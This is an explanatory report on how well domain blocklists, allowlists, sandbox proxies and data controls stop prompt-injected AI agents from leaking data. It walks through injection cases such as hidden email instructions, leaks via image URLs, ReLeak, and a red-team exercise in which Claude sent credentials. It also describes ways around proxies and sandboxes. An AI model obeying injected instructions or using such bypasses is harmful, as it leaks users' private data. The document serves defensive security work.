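# Do domain blocklists stop compromised AI agents from leaking data?

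## How a compromised agent leaks data, and where a blocklist can act

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a command shell or an email account. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition, though its own working description is also based on the use of external tools. An agent can read email, look up a supplier and draft a reply. It can also send information outside the organisation that runs it, and an outsider can sometimes get it to do so. Security engineers call this exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. A common defence is a blocklist, which stops the agent from contacting a list of known bad domains while allowing all others.

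An outsider can compromise an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads and then obeys. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack completely because a database can handle commands and data separately. But a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in way to separate its owner's instructions from a stranger's. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely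 fixed, and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs. One such safeguard is egress control, which restricts what may leave a system over the network.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a made-up secret, a web page to summarise and a mock tool that only recorded what the agent tried to send. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, leaked nothing under ten kinds of plainly worded attack. When Rahman and Kim rewrote the same demand to read like a routine part of the task, the leak rate rose to 40% overall and to 100% for the most effective wordings. Telling the model to keep the secret confidential lowered the success rate of the rewritten attacks only slightly, from 38.1% to 31.9%. The ChatGPT product did not leak the secret in any of 48 valid trials, and Rahman and Kim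 could not establish why. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a small open model, which made the attacker's outbound request in 88 to 89% of the runs with hostile pages and in none of the 120 runs with harmless ones.

These figures are reason enough to design a network defence that assumes some agents will be compromised, meaning they will follow an attacker's instructions, usually without their users' knowledge. None of the figures measures how often today's best models are compromised.

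### Three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft.

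The first two conditions are hard to give up for most useful agents. People want an email assistant because it can read their mail, and anyone with the address can put text into that mail. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as meeting the third condition, even if it only loads an image, and also counts a link that the agent shows to its user and the user then clicks. Still, in a later note Willison judges the outward channel to be generally the easiest of the three to remove. A blocklist only narrows that channel, because it blocks the domains that somebody has already identified as bad and leaves the rest of the internet available.

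### One leak, step by step

Suppose Nadia, who keeps the accounts of a small firm, has an email assistant that can read her mailbox and open web pages. One night a stranger emails her what looks like a supplier's invoice. The email also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to look up her recent correspondence with the bank, then open a web address that includes figures from it. The address is at a domain the stranger registered a few days earlier. In the morning, Nadia asks the assistant to summarize her mail.

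The assistant reads the invoice along with everything else and produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the tool is the browser and the input is the web address. The program around the model, often called the harness, carries out the call. A computer needs a numerical network address to contact a domain, so the harness first sends the domain name to a resolver, a server of the DNS (the system that translates names into these addresses). The harness then opens a connection to the stranger's server, and the two machines agree on encryption. Finally, the harness sends the request, which contains the full web address and the bank figures, through that connection.

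The theft is now complete, and Nadia will still get her summary. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so the stranger only has to read the log. This works even if the server replies with an error page or doesn't reply, so a defence that inspects only the reply acts too late.

Four kinds of control could have stopped the request. A blocklist refuses the destinations on it and allows all others. An allowlist, also called default deny, allows only approved destinations. A URL provenance rule lets an agent open only addresses that came from an approved source, not ones the agent composed. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing content for sensitive data and blocks or reports it. Each control's capabilities depend on where it sits along the request's path.

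| Step | What is visible there | Controls that can act |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile message | Sender, text and links of the incoming mail | Mail filters; no outbound traffic exists yet |
| Tool call | The complete address and any attached data, in plain text | All four, if the harness includes them |
| DNS look-up | The domain name and the machine asking for it | Blocklist or allowlist in the resolver |
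| Connection | The network address and usually the domain name | Blocklist or allowlist in a firewall |
| Request | The complete address, but only for a proxy that decrypts traffic | Blocklist, allowlist or URL provenance rule in that proxy |
| Content | Text and files in the request, again only after decryption | DLP |

Filters at the first step can miss malicious messages, as ordinary mail filters do. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email that the security company Barracuda found in circulation. It contained a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant. The email came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge messages by the sender's reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

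A check can see the most at the tool call, because encryption has not yet begun. OpenAI applies its URL provenance rule here. An independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, records which addresses exist on the public web, and an agent may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already found it. An address containing Nadia's bank figures would fail this test even if its domain had a good reputation. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the system then either shows the user what it is about to transmit and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. However, a check at this point covers only the calls that the harness handles. If the agent can run its own programs, a call may contain only the command to start a program, without the connections that program later makes.

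Network controls cover any program on the machine, at the price of seeing less. The most common home for a blocklist is protective DNS, a DNS service that refuses to resolve the names on the list. It is cheap to run because one resolver can serve a whole company. But it handles names alone: it has no access to the rest of the address or to the content, and software that already has a numerical address, or asks a different resolver, bypasses it. (The look-up can itself carry data, in the name.)

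Nadia's case has a close parallel in ReLeak, a set of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Cato AI Labs disclosed on December 3, 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each attack began with an email the victim never had to open. The next ordinary work question brought the email into Copilot's context, and Copilot followed the instructions in it. Data then left through the address of an image, a link inside a document that Copilot saved, or code running in a sandbox. Microsoft's filters failed to catch the injected instructions, and the sandbox failed to block network access as it was supposed to. Microsoft repaired the flaws on its own servers between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no exploitation. The same team had found a forerunner the year before, which Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking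 down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

The image route matters most for blocklists because a blocklist in the victim's DNS resolver could not have blocked it. Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image, so the request to the attacker came from Microsoft rather than the victim's network, and the victim's resolver never received a look-up for the attacker's domain.

### What has to go right for a blocklist

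A blocklist's coverage is the share of malicious domains it contains. Nobody has a complete list of malicious domains, so researchers measure coverage against a reference collection, and the result depends on the collection's quality. Listing delay is the time between a stated starting event, such as a domain's registration or its first victim, and the domain's appearance on the blocklist. Decay is the loss of a blocklist's value as attackers abandon the domains on it, and domain churn is the rate at which they drop domains and take up new ones. High churn speeds up decay. It also makes delay more harmful, because an entry for a domain that attackers use for one day must arrive within hours to protect anyone.

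Coverage and delay are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes blocklists look more effective than they are. Suppose the stranger registers the domain at nine on Monday morning, Nadia's assistant contacts it at nine on Wednesday morning, and the blocklist adds it at three that afternoon. The listing delay is 54 hours measured from registration, or six hours measured from the first victim. A researcher who checks the list on Wednesday evening would count the domain towards coverage, even though Nadia's data leaked before the domain was listed.

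For a blocklist to stop a leak, three things must hold:

1. The data goes to a domain that a blocklist could reasonably contain. A domain the attacker registered for the purpose qualifies. A service that half the company uses does not, and Willison records leaks through Google Forms and through Anthropic's own programming interface.
2. The domain is on the list before the agent's first request to it. Where an attacker uses one domain against many victims, the early ones may lose their data and the later ones benefit from the listing.
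3. The control covers the path that the data takes. In the Bing case above, a list in the victim's resolver would have failed on this point, however complete it was.

The chance that the blocklist stops a given leak is the product of three probabilities:

P(stop) = P(first) × P(second given first) × P(third given first and second)

The second factor is the chance that a domain is listed in time, given that it is a candidate for listing at all. Studies of phishing blocklists examine roughly this population of domains, so their coverage figures can inform the second factor but not the first or third. Anyone who quotes such a figure as the share of agent leaks a blocklist would stop is assuming that the other two factors equal 1.

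Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. Out of 100 attempted leaks, 60 go to a domain that a blocklist could contain. For 30 of those, the domain is on the list in time, and 27 of the 30 pass through the control and are blocked. P(stop) is therefore 0.27, and the other 73 leaks succeed. A much faster list that raised the second factor from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise P(stop) to 0.486. A perfect list and a perfect control would raise it only to 0.6, because neither changes the first factor.

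The formula treats a leak as a random draw, which suits an attacker who sends the same message to thousands of mailboxes and moves on. It overstates the protection when the attacker picks a target and can try again. If three attempts each had an independent 0.27 chance of failing, all three would fail about 2% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a second try at a blocked domain will fail like the first, but an attacker can change the domain or the route. Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

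People disagree about what to conclude from a number like 0.27. Some argue that a blocklist takes little effort to run and disrupts little, so it is worth having as a first layer of defence even if it stops only a quarter of leaks. Others think unknown destinations should be blocked by default, and would let an agent reach only those on an allowlist. Still others argue that the destination is the wrong thing to check, since a reputable site can receive stolen data. They would control the data itself by inspecting what goes out, restricting which addresses an agent may open, or using information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks any action that would send it where it may not go.

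## The case for blocklists as a cheap first layer

The most prominent supporters of blocklists are national cyber agencies, which usually favour them in the form of protective DNS. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched a protective DNS service for public bodies in 2017. About 7.2 million people used it in 2023, according to *Considerations for Protective DNS Server* (2026), a draft document for internet engineers. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers a similar service to federal civilian agencies. *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (Rose, Liu and Gibson, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations to use protective DNS "wherever technically feasible". Two of its three authors work for Infoblox, which sells such services.

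These programmes protect people and ordinary software, and the case for using blocklists with AI agents extends the case for using them there. The NCSC's wider defence programme aims to prevent "the majority of the harm caused by the majority of the cyber-attacks", as quoted in *PDNS* by Nominet, the company that used to run the British service. This goal is for a whole population, so a control can serve it well even if a persistent attacker gets past it.

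Suppose a firm expects leaks through its agents to cost £10,000 a year. A blocklist with the illustrative P(stop) of 0.27 would save it about £2,700 a year, if the leaks it stops cost about as much as those it misses. That is a good return on a control that costs almost nothing. The saving shrinks if another control would have stopped the same leaks. For example, a firm that already restricts its agents to a short allowlist gains little from a blocklist, because the allowlist blocks any domain that isn't on it.

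### Low cost, little disruption and the open web

Protective DNS only adds a list check to a look-up that would normally happen anyway. *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, explains that an organisation can start simply by pointing its look-ups at the provider's server. Nobody has to install software on each machine, and some services, such as the public resolver Quad9, are free. If a name is on the list, the resolver can answer that no address exists. To an agent this looks much like a dead link, so it can often carry on with the rest of its task.

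Blocklists also seem to interrupt little legitimate work. In 2020 the British service blocked nearly 105 million of more than 237 billion look-ups, according to Information Security Buzz, so at most about 0.04% of look-ups were blocked by mistake. The blocked share was higher in 2022, at about 1.4%, and the totals do not show how many blocks were errors. A low share is also limited evidence for blocklists, because a list that misses most bad domains blocks very little too.

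The argument for blocklists that applies most directly to agents is that they allow access to the open web without anyone having to approve each site in advance. An agent that files expenses might need only four domains, which an allowlist can name. But if Nadia asks her assistant to compare prices from suppliers she has never used, it may have to visit dozens of sites that no administrator has approved. Universities have a similar problem. *DNS blocking in practice* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes research and education networks whose look-ups are as varied as their users, and presents protective DNS as a notable way to reduce the risk.

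Vendors have started to put similar checks in the software around a model. Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, includes a filter for malicious links. Such a filter could block one bad page on an otherwise harmless site, which protective DNS cannot do, but it still lets through any address it does not recognise as malicious.

### Reused domains, later victims and logs

A blocklist can only help if attackers use domains that its compilers know about. NSA and CISA write that malicious domain names are "often known or knowable". An attacker who keeps a domain for months, or returns to an old one, gives the compilers time to find it. Only independent measurements of coverage and domain churn can establish how often attackers do this.

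Some providers also try to catch domains that nobody has reported. Some malware generates domain names by formula to get around fixed lists. These names tend to look random, so a resolver can flag them by their spelling. All nine commercial services that NSA and CISA compared said they could do this. The agencies relied on public information, mainly company literature, and did no formal testing, so their comparison doesn't show how well the detection worked. A name chosen by hand to resemble a real supplier's, like the stranger's in Nadia's case, would probably not look random.

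Blocklists also let one victim's report protect others. In Britain, the NCSC's Share and Defend service combines reports from the public with threat intelligence from industry and protective DNS providers. It passes the results to internet providers, which block the sites for their customers, according to Computer Weekly. If the stranger sent the same invoice to a thousand firms, a report from one of the first to receive it could protect most of the rest.

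This depends on somebody noticing. A person who types a password into a fake bank page may realise the mistake within minutes and report it. But Nadia gets the summary she asked for and has no reason to suspect a leak, so her firm may never report the domain. Blocklists therefore probably protect later victims less from leaks through agents than from ordinary phishing, unless something other than the user detects the leak.

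DNS logs are one way to detect it. I think they are the strongest part of the agencies' case, because they are useful even when the block fails.

NSA and CISA note that an organisation can search its past look-ups for domains that are later found to be malicious. In the earlier example, the blocklist adds the stranger's domain at three on Wednesday afternoon, six hours too late. If the firm has kept its logs, a search that evening would show that the machine running Nadia's assistant looked up the domain at nine that morning. The firm could then disconnect the assistant, find the hostile email and warn the bank, but it could not tell from the log which figures the assistant sent. CISA lets agencies download their own records for this sort of analysis (*Protective DNS FAQ*, 2024).

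Blocks can also help detect a compromised agent. An email assistant has little reason to contact a domain on a malware list, so a single refused look-up may be the first sign that it is following someone else's instructions. However, somebody has to read the alert, and NSA and CISA warn administrators to plan for the extra work.

NSA and CISA tell customers not to rely on protective DNS alone, since some traffic bypasses it, and advise firms to block their machines from using other DNS resolvers. That advice matters more for an agent that can run its own programs.

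### What counts of blocked look-ups measure

Supporters often cite how many look-ups their services block. These totals are very large, but they vary for reasons mostly unrelated to the number of attacks.

| Service and period | Blocked look-ups | Domains involved | Blocked look-ups per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| British protective DNS, 2020 | 105 million | 160,000 | about 660 |
| British protective DNS, 2022 | 11 billion | 420,000 | about 26,000 |
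| Quad9's 50 most-blocked domains, January to June 2026 | over 14 billion | 50 | over 280 million |

The figures for 2022 come from *Considerations for Protective DNS Server*, and those for 2026 from Quad9's *Trends H1 2026* (2026). Between 2020 and 2022, the British service's blocked look-ups rose about 105-fold, while the number of domains involved rose less than threefold. Nobody should conclude that the service prevented 105 times as many thefts. (Quad9's ratio is especially high because it covers only the most-blocked domains.)

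Repeated attempts can easily produce such totals. If malware on one laptop tries to reach its controller once a minute and the resolver blocks every attempt, that laptop generates 525,600 blocked look-ups in a year. Two hundred such laptops would match the British total for 2020. Each of them might have lost no data, or lost it through another route that the resolver did not cover.

Some blocks have nothing to do with theft. DNSFilter (2026), a company that sells DNS filtering, says it handles over 200 billion look-ups a day and blocks about 7% of them, or about 14 billion. It counts hundreds of millions of these a day as threats, which is well under a tenth of its blocks. Yet the company says every blocked request means "phishing attempts fail, and malware isn't executed". A blocked look-up stops that one connection, but the attacker may have a second domain, and the user might never have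 entered a password.

A count of blocked look-ups can't show what share of malicious look-ups the service blocked, because it leaves out the ones the service allowed. A service that blocks a billion might have missed ten million or ten billion.

### The one-third estimate

In *The Economic Value of DNS Security*, Shostack, Jacobs and Baker started instead from actual breaches. The Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit that helped to develop Quad9, published their report in 2019. The researchers used VERIS, a standard vocabulary for describing security incidents, to pick out the attackers' actions that protective DNS might reasonably hinder, including phishing, malware's contact with its controllers and the export of data. Verizon, which compiles an annual report on data breaches, then searched its private records and found at least one of those actions in 3,668 of 11,079 confirmed breaches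 over five years, or 33.1%.

Shostack and colleagues modeled the cost of those breaches using published loss figures, with a mean loss of $2.8 million and a median of $70,000. Their simulation of the 3,668 breaches gave a total loss of about $10 billion. The mean is far above the median, which implies that a few very large breaches account for most of the money. The savings would therefore depend heavily on whether protective DNS could have stopped those few.

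The report says that protective DNS "could have played a role" in mitigating these breaches, but that its efficacy is unknown. The press release, Global Cyber Alliance's *Use of DNS Firewalls Could Reduce 33% of All Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), omits this caveat and says the technology could prevent 33% of breaches.

A breach entered the count if protective DNS was relevant to any one of its steps. To stop the breach, the resolver would also have needed the right domain on its list before the look-up, and the attacker would have needed to have no other way in or out. Shostack and colleagues judged protective DNS to be highly effective against some actions and only minimally effective against others, but counted them all alike. If protective DNS would have stopped half of the 3,668 breaches counted, the share of all breaches prevented would be 16.6%. If it would have stopped a quarter,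 the share would be 8.3%.

So protective DNS could have prevented at most 33% of the breaches as Verizon recorded them. This is not a strict bound for all breaches, because investigators often cannot establish everything that malware did. Shostack and colleagues think their count of relevant breaches is probably somewhat low for this reason. They still suggest that organisations treat one-third as a "ballpark upper end" for how often the control is relevant.

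The estimate is even less informative for agents. It effectively assumes that every relevant domain was on the list in time, which sets the second factor of P(stop) to 1. The records also cover 2012 to 2017, before anyone gave language models access to company mailboxes, and stolen data may take quite a different mix of routes now.

### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

On November 24, 2026, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that they considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel. They thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks they had seen, which gives supporters of basic defences an argument. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although Martin (2026), in *UK cyber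 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the NCSC expects this could change if future tools prioritise stealth.

The statement supports the idea that cheap, familiar controls are still worth running, and the noise is a reason to keep logs. The statement offers much less support for blocklists in particular. The NCSC was describing outsiders who use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in an organisation's internet-facing systems. In Nadia's case, the agent belongs to the victim and sends the data out in its own request. Neither Johnson nor Martin mentions blocklists among the NCSC's recommendations. The officials do recommend zero trust, an approach that trusts no user, machine or service by default. Rose and colleagues count protective DNS as a possible part of zero trust, but an allowlist fits the principle better. Even if good practice as a whole would stop nearly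 every attack, we still wouldn't know how much any single control contributes.

Faster attacks may also make blocklists less useful. Johnson reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker's agent found and exploited a flaw at an Argentine healthcare organisation within 90 minutes. Other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes the attackers harder to recognise by their tools. If they also used a new domain for each target, blocking the domain one victim reported would do little to protect the next.

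The claim that the attacks were not novel describes what the NCSC saw that autumn. A week later, the agency's tone was more urgent. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the agency warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The agency's advice was again mainly about what organisations expose to the internet and how quickly they patch it, rather than what their own agents may send out.

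## The case for refusing every destination not on an approved list

The stranger who emailed Nadia could register another domain in minutes, so nobody can list in advance every domain that attackers will use. But the owner of the expenses agent can easily name the four domains it needs. An allowlist permits only those four, so it refuses the stranger's domain even if nobody has ever reported it, and listing delay no longer matters. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, calls the allowlist "the primary defense" against an agent that has been tricked into sending data out by web request.

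In the earlier illustrative example, 60 of 100 attempted leaks went to domains that a blocklist could contain, and the blocklist stopped 27. An allowlist would refuse all 60. If the other 40 went to reputable services, and the agent didn't need the services used in 30 of them, the allowlist would refuse those 30 as well, for a total of 90. If the control again covered 90% of the traffic, it would stop 81 leaks, whereas even a perfect blocklist could stop only 60. But if the list included all of those reputable services, the allowlist would stop only 54.

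Anthropic came to favour hard limits on what an agent can reach partly because of its own tests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving malicious instructions to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The instructions looked like routine work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. The company concluded that only limits outside the model would work, including egress controls that block the request "regardless of intent". The exercise didn't test an allowlist, but a working one would have blocked the request unless the outside address was on the list.

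Training helps against ordinary prompt injection, but less against a persistent attacker. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic has since replaced, succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was 5 to 6%.

### How a default-deny proxy works

Suppose Nadia's firm runs its expenses agent in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the programs an agent starts. A hostile receipt gets the agent to start a program that tries to send data to the stranger's domain. In Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic documents in detail, the attempt goes like this:

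1. The program has no direct route to the internet. On Linux it runs in a separate network space with no connection to the firm's network. On macOS the operating system blocks connections other than the one to a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others.
2. The program asks the proxy to connect it to the stranger's domain. Settings inside the sandbox tell programs where to find the proxy.
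3. The proxy compares the host name with its lists of denied and allowed domains.
4. If the name is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its network address and opens the connection. If the name is on neither list, the proxy refuses the connection or holds it until somebody approves it.
5. Claude Code includes the name of any refused host in the command's result.

The proxy runs outside the sandbox, so the agent's program can't simply go around it. The proxy looks up an address only after the name has passed the check, so a refused request never produces a DNS look-up, which could itself carry data. It then refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as those of the user's own machine, unless the user has approved the address.

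A firewall can enforce an approved list for an agent's browser. *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a design in which the browser sits in a private network and all its traffic passes through the firewall. The firewall reads the destination's name from the start of each connection, before encryption begins, so it has to let a connection start before it can refuse it. The browser may also look up domain names separately, so AWS recommends adding a DNS filter.

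A log of refusals is useful here for the same reason as with protective DNS, and it can catch more. An expenses agent with four approved domains triggers an alert whenever it tries a fifth, while a blocklist triggers none for a domain it doesn't list. Many of these attempts will be harmless, since agents often follow links. AWS's firewall can log both blocked connections and basic details of all traffic. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar records for Codex, its coding agent, although users have to turn on log export.

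### Matching names, and what encryption hides

An allowlist entry can match one exact host name or use a wildcard to match many. The same text can mean different things in different products. The table uses the rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex on a user's own machine and GitHub's published rules for its Copilot cloud agent.

| Entry | Product | example.com | api.example.com |
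|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Codex | Allowed | Refused |
| `*.example.com` | Codex | Refused | Allowed |
| `**.example.com` | Codex | Allowed | Allowed |
| `example.com` | Copilot | Allowed | Allowed |

An administrator who copies a list from Codex to Copilot may approve more hosts than intended. In Codex, a single `*` allows every public host that no rule denies, which turns the allowlist into a blocklist. A denial always overrides an approval.

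Wildcards are most dangerous on domains that many customers share. If the expenses agent needs one storage area on Amazon's cloud, an entry for everything under amazonaws.com will cover it, but it will also cover storage that any other customer rents, including the stranger. AWS warns about this for its own domain, and PromptArmor advises approving the exact host instead.

Even an exact entry allows access to a whole host. The program gives the proxy the host name before encryption starts, then sends the path (the part of the address after the host name) and any data encrypted. The proxy therefore can't distinguish a page the agent needs from an upload form on the same host.

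The proxy also relies on the destination name the program gives it. Anthropic and AWS warn that hostile software may be able to get past the filter by misstating its destination. For customers who need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic suggests a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Programs in the sandbox then have to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy handles passwords and private files in readable form.

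### What the vendors offer

Four coding agents show how much the settings vary.

| Agent | Default state | Ready-made lists | Limits finer than the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Sandbox off; once on, the allowed list is empty | None | Port |
| Codex, local | Network off; if the user turns it on, unrestricted unless the proxy is also on | None | Request method |
| Codex, cloud | Network off while the agent works | Common dependencies, or all domains | Request method |
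| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Firewall and recommended list on | Software packages, containers, certificates and browser downloads | Path |

Claude chat also runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. PromptArmor lists a Claude chat setting that lets an organisation allow network access and enter approved domains.

Claude Code offers a full default-deny system, but users have to switch it on. Until they do, Claude Code relies on rules about which actions need permission. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The agent may also retry a refused command outside the sandbox, subject to the approval rules. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

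Local Codex starts with the network off, which is safer, but its network switch and its proxy are separate settings. A user who turns on the network to install one package without knowing about the proxy gives the agent's programs unrestricted access. The proxy's approved list starts empty, so once the proxy is on, it refuses every outside destination that the user hasn't added.

Codex in the cloud allows network access while it prepares the working environment, then turns it off before the agent starts. Users can restore access with the list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which contains 71 domains that programmers commonly need. The list includes github.com and google.com, and PromptArmor advises caution with both because an attacker can receive data through services on them. The Balanced preset for Docker's agent sandboxes also covers code hosts and cloud services. Ready-made lists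 save effort, but they allow many more domains than the four our expenses agent needs.

Both versions of Codex can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that programs normally use to retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads, which mostly use POST. The restriction wouldn't have stopped Nadia's leak, because opening a web address sends a GET request. It also only works if Codex can inspect the traffic. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) explains that local Codex disables one type of proxy connection in this mode because it can't check whether the encrypted traffic inside is read-only.

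The vendors are fairly open about the gaps. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its domain list doesn't limit the agent's separate tool for fetching web pages. GitHub's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers, which connect an agent to other services, or the steps that set up the agent's environment. Both gaps violate the third condition for stopping a leak, that the control must cover the path the data takes. GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall, and Anthropic warns that any setup that permits outbound traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read.

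OpenAI applies the strictest rule to its own training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, the company trains its most advanced models with no live internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the measure followed a series of incidents. The rule mainly guards against what the models themselves might do, not against a stranger's email. Engineers can also gather training material in advance, whereas Nadia's assistant has to read mail as it arrives.

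For ordinary users, Codex has a less drastic option. By default, its web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can search the web without contacting the sites in the results. The results may be out of date, and OpenAI still tells users to treat them as untrusted.

### Broken tasks and tired users

Default deny suits the expenses agent much better than it suits Nadia's price comparison. Her assistant finds many of the suppliers' sites only as it works, so nobody can approve them in advance.

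Approving the right site may not be enough for an agent to use it. AWS notes that some of its documentation pages load fully only if the list also includes two other domains that supply parts of the page. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't reach even an approved host, because they ignore the proxy settings and try to connect directly. OpenAI says that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, one user complained that only common package sites worked even after choosing full access. That is a single anecdote, and the vendors' documentation doesn't give the share of tasks that an allowlist breaks.

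Breakage can also weaken security, because the quickest fix for a failing command is often to allow a broad wildcard or run the command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, running a command outside the sandbox removes all of its network limits, as well as its file limits.

A system can instead ask the user about each new domain, but people tire of answering. In Anthropic's records, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company found that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of these requests were probably legitimate, but the high approval rate suggests that a user could easily approve the stranger's domain, particularly if it looked like a supplier's.

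Anthropic also measured an 84% drop in permission prompts when it introduced the sandbox. The agent could work freely inside the boundary and had to ask only before crossing it.

This is good evidence that firm limits can replace many small decisions, but it doesn't show that allowlists are less disruptive than blocklists. The comparison was with a system that required the user's approval before it changed files, ran commands or used the network, whereas a blocklist requires no approval. The sandbox also restricts file access, and Anthropic doesn't report how much of the fall came from that and how much from the network limits.

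### Lists for one agent and one task

Much of the trouble comes from using one list for many kinds of work. A company-wide list has to include every domain that any agent needs, so it is too broad for most agents, and it is still too narrow for a few. PromptArmor recommends adding only the domains that an agent's job requires.

Several products now support tailored lists of approved destinations. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes automated workflows that each have their own list, such as one containing basic infrastructure, the sites that Python programmers use and one named domain. Claude Science groups its built-in list by purpose, and members can switch off any group except package management, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements*. AWS says that companies serving many customers want separate rules for each customer, or even for each browser launch.

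Nadia's firm could split her work in the same way. Her email assistant could have a short list of approved destinations, while a second agent compared prices on the open web without access to her mailbox. A hostile page might still compromise the second agent, but that agent could leak only what Nadia had told it, such as the quantities she wanted to buy. The split is less convenient because she would have to pass information between the two agents herself.

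Claude Code can narrow the list further by approving hosts for one command at a time. In its auto mode, the agent names the hosts a command needs, and a second model, called a classifier, reviews them together with the command. An approved host stays reachable only while that command runs. This avoids both a long-lived list and repeated prompts to the user.

However, an attacker may have compromised the agent that proposes the hosts. The agent could then ask for the stranger's domain, and the classifier would have to catch the request. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour before it happens. That figure doesn't measure prompt injection, but it shows that the classifier misses things, whereas a fixed list of host names doesn't rely on a classifier's judgement. Administrators who want the firmer guarantee can lock the list. Claude Code then refuses any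 extra hosts the agent proposes, so somebody has to work out in advance which ones the task needs.

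## The case for controlling the data instead of the destination

An allowlist treats a domain as either safe or unsafe, but the safety of a request also depends on what the agent puts in it. Nadia's assistant can safely open a supplier's website to check a price, but it leaks her bank figures if it sends them to the same site. An allowlist that includes the site permits both requests. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a fixed list of sites is either insecure or too restrictive. The alternative is to control the data, so that no single run of an agent can combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

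### Repeated attempts and the Rule of Two

Willison's remark that 99% is a failing grade was a reply to an article in *The Economist*. The article urged AI engineers to copy Victorian builders, who allowed for unreliable iron by making their structures stronger than necessary. Extra strength helps when iron fails at random, but an attacker can choose where to strike.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300, and 300 emails cost almost nothing to send. The formula can overstate the danger. For Claude Opus 4.7 it predicts nearly 10% after 100 attempts, compared with the 5 to 6% mentioned earlier. Even so, making 100 attempts instead of one raised the attacker's chances at least fiftyfold.

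Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks bypassed a combination of two trained defences with a 100% success rate, and 12 other defences with similar ease.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for theft into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

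- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

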